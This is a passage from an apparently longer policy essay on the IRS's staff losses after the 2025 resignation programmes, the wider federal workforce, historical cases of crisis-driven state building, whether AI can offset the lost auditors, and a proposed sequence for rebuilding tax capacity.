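Later laws took back or blocked about two-thirds of the money, leaving $25.9 billion, according to *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In January 2025 the new administration froze hiring and offered federal employees several months' pay if they resigned. In its *Snapshot Report* (2026), TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, counted 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. The IRS hired about 2,000 people in the same period, for a net loss of 28%. About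 a third of its revenue agents left.

The table combines revenue from audits with the inspector general's staff counts reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The first two revenue figures are calculated from the reported percentage changes. The US fiscal year ends in September.

| | Staff who audit taxpayers and collect debts | Revenue from audits in that fiscal year |
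|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2023 | 20,098 | About $7.1 billion |
| End of fiscal 2024 | 27,217 | About $10 billion |
| End of fiscal 2025 | 19,612 | $6.5 billion |
| 10 January 2026 | 17,517 | Not yet available |

The IRS lost slightly more enforcement staff in one year than it gained the year before, and by January 2026 it had 13% fewer than before the expansion. It began 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025. It started no audits of small businesses or self-employed people from March to September because managers did not know what staff they would have, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

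However, total federal tax revenue reached a record $5.3 trillion in the same year. The $3.5 billion drop in audit revenue was less than 0.1% of that, because employers withhold most of the tax on wages whether or not the IRS has auditors. Total enforcement revenue fell only from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, because the IRS had restarted the automatic letters it sends to people who owe tax.

The larger effects may take years to appear, because audits often take years and taxpayers need time to notice that the risk of an audit has fallen. The Yale Budget Lab forecast that losing about 18,000 IRS employees would cost the government a net $159 billion over ten years, or up to $1.6 trillion if many more people evaded tax, according to Accounting Today's *IRS lost 31% of auditors in DOGE downsizing*. The lower forecast averages about $16 billion a year, which is more than the agency's ordinary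 annual budget and well above the first year's losses.

The IRS's losses are more serious than the total suggests if the government plans to replace wage taxes with taxes on AI profits. The IRS can still collect taxes on wages through withholding, but AI may make withholding less useful. Auditors matter most for taxing business profits, and the IRS has lost a third of the agents it would need for that work.

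### Who left, and who came back

GAO concluded that the IRS's staff cuts were neither targeted nor strategic. Nobody who applied for the first resignation programme was refused, and the Treasury turned down only nine tax-season employees for the second. The agency also lost 17% of its personnel staff, and those who remained had to process resignations before they could plan for replacements. In the unit that detects fraudulent refunds, junior staff took over the duties of senior colleagues who had resigned.

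Service worsened after a delay. The IRS had required tax-season staff who resigned to stay until the busiest months were over, and the 2025 season went well. Once they had left, the average time to process a paper return reached 36 days, compared with 27 a year earlier and 15 in 2019. The Civil Service Archive summarises a Brookings analysis that found slower processing and worse phone service in the 2026 season too.

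The IRS lost 40% of its employees aged 55 or over and 43% of those under 25, its heaviest losses by age group. Almost 40% of those who left had more than 11 years' experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026). The agency therefore lost many of the staff who could train new employees, along with many employees who had just begun their training.

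The IRS soon invited 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation to return, and 422 had done so by January 2026. In February it also moved 1,173 employees from other units to answer taxpayers' calls because it was short of junior staff. More than half of those moved came from senior grades. They kept their pay while doing much lower-grade work, and their own units lost their expertise.

By November 2026, the inspector general considered the IRS's headcount "consistent with historical staffing" but noted that many experienced employees had left, according to *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman 2026). As the staffing table shows, headcount is a poor measure of recovery. The agency's hiring does not suggest that it is replacing the lost expertise. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad 2026) calculates from official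 data that the agency hired one revenue agent in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 370 in the same months of a typical year.

### The wider federal workforce

The US federal government had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than on 20 January 2025, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes*, though some of the defence figures are incomplete. More than 141,000 people took deferred resignation.

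Overall, 2026 looks like the start of a recovery. People are leaving at about the usual rate, and permanent hiring has risen from about 7,000 a month early in the year to between 11,000 and 13,000 since May. But Haddad found that, of the 24 agencies that normally do most of the hiring, only the Justice Department and NASA were hiring permanent staff at their usual rate or faster. Since January 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs has lost about 2,600 of the examiners who decide disability claims and hired 19. The IRS has hired 822 tax examiners in 2026, but all but one are temporary or on fixed terms, and many may leave before they have much experience to pass on.

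Some agencies have had to replace people they had just paid to leave. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes an analysis that found agencies had refilled 20,600 of the 141,000 vacated jobs. OPM disputed the findings, but its own figure, that about 85% of the leavers had not been replaced, is consistent with them. If the other 85% of jobs were unnecessary, the programme removed them without compulsory layoffs. But for each job an agency refilled, it paid the previous holder for months of leave and then had to recruit and train someone new.

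The government may also have trouble attracting people. *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in November OPM's director and the transportation secretary urged students at a Texas university to consider federal careers. OPM would have to lead any larger rebuilding, but it has cut its own staff by a third and wants to cut more, according to *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* (Heckman, 2026). On 1 December, OPM also took two public workforce dashboards offline while it reviewed their data (Heckman, 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*).

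### When crises have built states

History also offers reasons to expect late reform to succeed. Besley and Persson, who model state capacity as an investment, found that countries that had fought more foreign wars tended to have greater fiscal capacity later. Nearly everyone benefits from defence, so groups that disagree about other spending can agree to strengthen the tax system.

The United States expanded its capacity to collect income tax during the Second World War. The number of people who owed federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and from 1943 employers withheld the tax from wages. This expansion built on Social Security. Employers had been withholding Social Security contributions since 1937, so they already kept the necessary records, and tens of millions of workers had Social Security numbers. Wages were also rising rapidly.

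Economic crises can have a similar effect. In *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1993), Allan Drazen and Vittorio Grilli model two groups that both want a government to fix its finances but disagree about who should pay. Each waits for the other to give in. High inflation makes waiting more painful for both, so they agree sooner, and both can end up better off than if inflation had stayed moderate. However, Drazen and Grilli explain only why politicians would finally agree to a tax, and assume that the government can then collect it.

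During the pandemic, governments built some large programmes within weeks. On 20 March 2020, Britain announced a furlough scheme that paid most of the wages of people who could not work, and it opened the scheme for claims a month later. The tax authority could move so fast because employers already sent it payroll data every payday. American states struggled more to expand unemployment insurance. Many relied on decades-old computer systems, and they had little means of checking the self-employed people who became eligible. Congress's auditors later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion from the unemployment programmes.

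Georgia is a better example of a country that rebuilt a weak state. After the revolution of 2003, its new government dismissed thousands of corrupt police officers and tax officials, and cut the number of taxes from 21 to six. Tax revenue rose from about 12% of GDP to about 25% within a few years. Foreign donors helped pay officials' salaries at first. Much of the extra revenue came from people who had owed tax but bribed officials to avoid paying it. A government whose tax base had moved abroad would not have this unpaid tax to collect.

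Crises have therefore helped governments build political will and put existing systems to new uses more than they have helped them quickly replace missing records and staff. A crisis caused by AI might also unite people less than a war would. If AI impoverished office workers and enriched shareholders, the two groups would disagree about the very tax the government needed.

### Whether AI can replace the lost staff

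AI might make rebuilding less important by doing the work of the people who left. Trump administration officials expect it to help the IRS choose whom to audit and carry out audits with fewer staff, but have not published a comprehensive plan, according to The Accountant.

The first projects have been slow. The IRS hoped scanning paper returns would offset some of its staff losses in the 2026 tax season, but the scanning programme was already late, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. FedScoop reports delays and bugs in Taxpayer 360, a tool that will use AI to help staff answer taxpayers' questions. The technology division, which has to install such systems, lost 29% of its staff to departures and others to reassignment.

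These delays are due more to the agency than to AI. Current models can read tax returns, draft letters and rewrite old software, and they will probably improve. How much they help depends on how much of the job they can do. Suppose an office has lost 300 of its 1,000 auditors, and reading documents takes up 40% of an audit. If AI cuts reading time by 60%, each audit takes 24% less time, and the remaining 700 auditors can do as much as 921 could before. To make up for the whole loss, AI would have to cut audit time by 30%, which is achievable if it can also help with legal analysis and correspondence.

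A government still needs some knowledge of its own to buy such a system and check that it works:

- Auditors who can recognise a correct decision, including in unusual cases.
- Past cases with reliable outcomes that the supplier has never seen, for testing.
- Engineers who understand the agency's old software well enough to connect the new system to it.
- Buyers who can judge whether the price is reasonable and what it would cost to switch suppliers.
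- Officials with the legal power to act on the results and defend them in court.

An agency can check an AI system's work with a small number of skilled people. For example, its own auditors could examine a random sample of 400 companies the system had cleared, to estimate how often it clears companies wrongly. If they found errors in 5% of cases, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 7%. At 30 hours a case, the check would take 12,000 hours, or about eight auditors for a year. An agency with 20 good auditors could manage this, but one with none would have to rely on the supplier's claims about accuracy.

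AI reduces the number of experts a government needs but makes those who remain more valuable. It can also preserve some of their knowledge if, before leaving, they record how they made difficult decisions. A system that finds more tax evasion raises revenue only if someone follows up on the cases it finds, which the tax department described by Bullock and colleagues failed to do.

### A sequence for late reform

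A government that has lost much of its capacity should first protect the systems that bring in most of its revenue. These are usually tax withholding, payment processing and automatic reminders, which need few staff for the money they collect. The IRS collected 17% more overdue tax in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, largely because of automatic notices. The engineers who maintain these systems should therefore be the last people a government lets go.

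Next, the agency should keep the experts it still has. In the staffing example, cutting annual departures from 7% to 5% restores headcount in the fourth year instead of the fifth, and it preserves experience that new recruits would need years to gain. The agency should also invite former employees back before they settle into other jobs, and use senior staff to cover junior vacancies only if it has no alternative.

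The remaining staff can't do everything, so ministers have to narrow their tasks. Georgia did this by abolishing most of its taxes. In 2025, by contrast, Congress gave the IRS new deductions for tips and overtime to administer while its staff were leaving. IRS managers expected several departments to start the next tax season short of staff or training. For a weakened tax office, a simple levy on AI sales would be a better start than a tax on AI rent. Ministers should announce which tasks they have postponed, so that people don't mistake the gap for normal service. They should also keep a few random audits of every kind of taxpayer, so that no one can count on escaping an audit.

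The agency can then borrow capacity for work it can't postpone. Retired officials could return part-time, and other departments or countries could lend specialists. Tax Inspectors Without Borders, a joint programme of the OECD and the United Nations, sends experienced auditors to work on real cases alongside local staff in developing countries, and has helped those countries collect more than $2 billion in extra tax. Consultants can also fill gaps, but they take their knowledge with them when the contract ends, so the agency should require them to work with its own staff, who should handle the last cases alone.

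It should expand only after that, and no faster than its experts can teach. Suppose a unit has ten experienced auditors and needs 40, and can train one recruit for every two auditors in a course that lasts two years. Even if nobody leaves, it will have 15 auditors after two years, about 22 after four, 33 after six, and more than 40 only after eight. Extra money can't shorten this timeline much unless the unit borrows teachers.

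Rebuilding also needs funding that lasts at least as long as the training. The IRS received funding that was supposed to last nine years, but lost most of it within four. A legislature can't fully prevent its successors from withdrawing funding, but it can pay early for training, data and software, which are harder to take back than promised future salaries.
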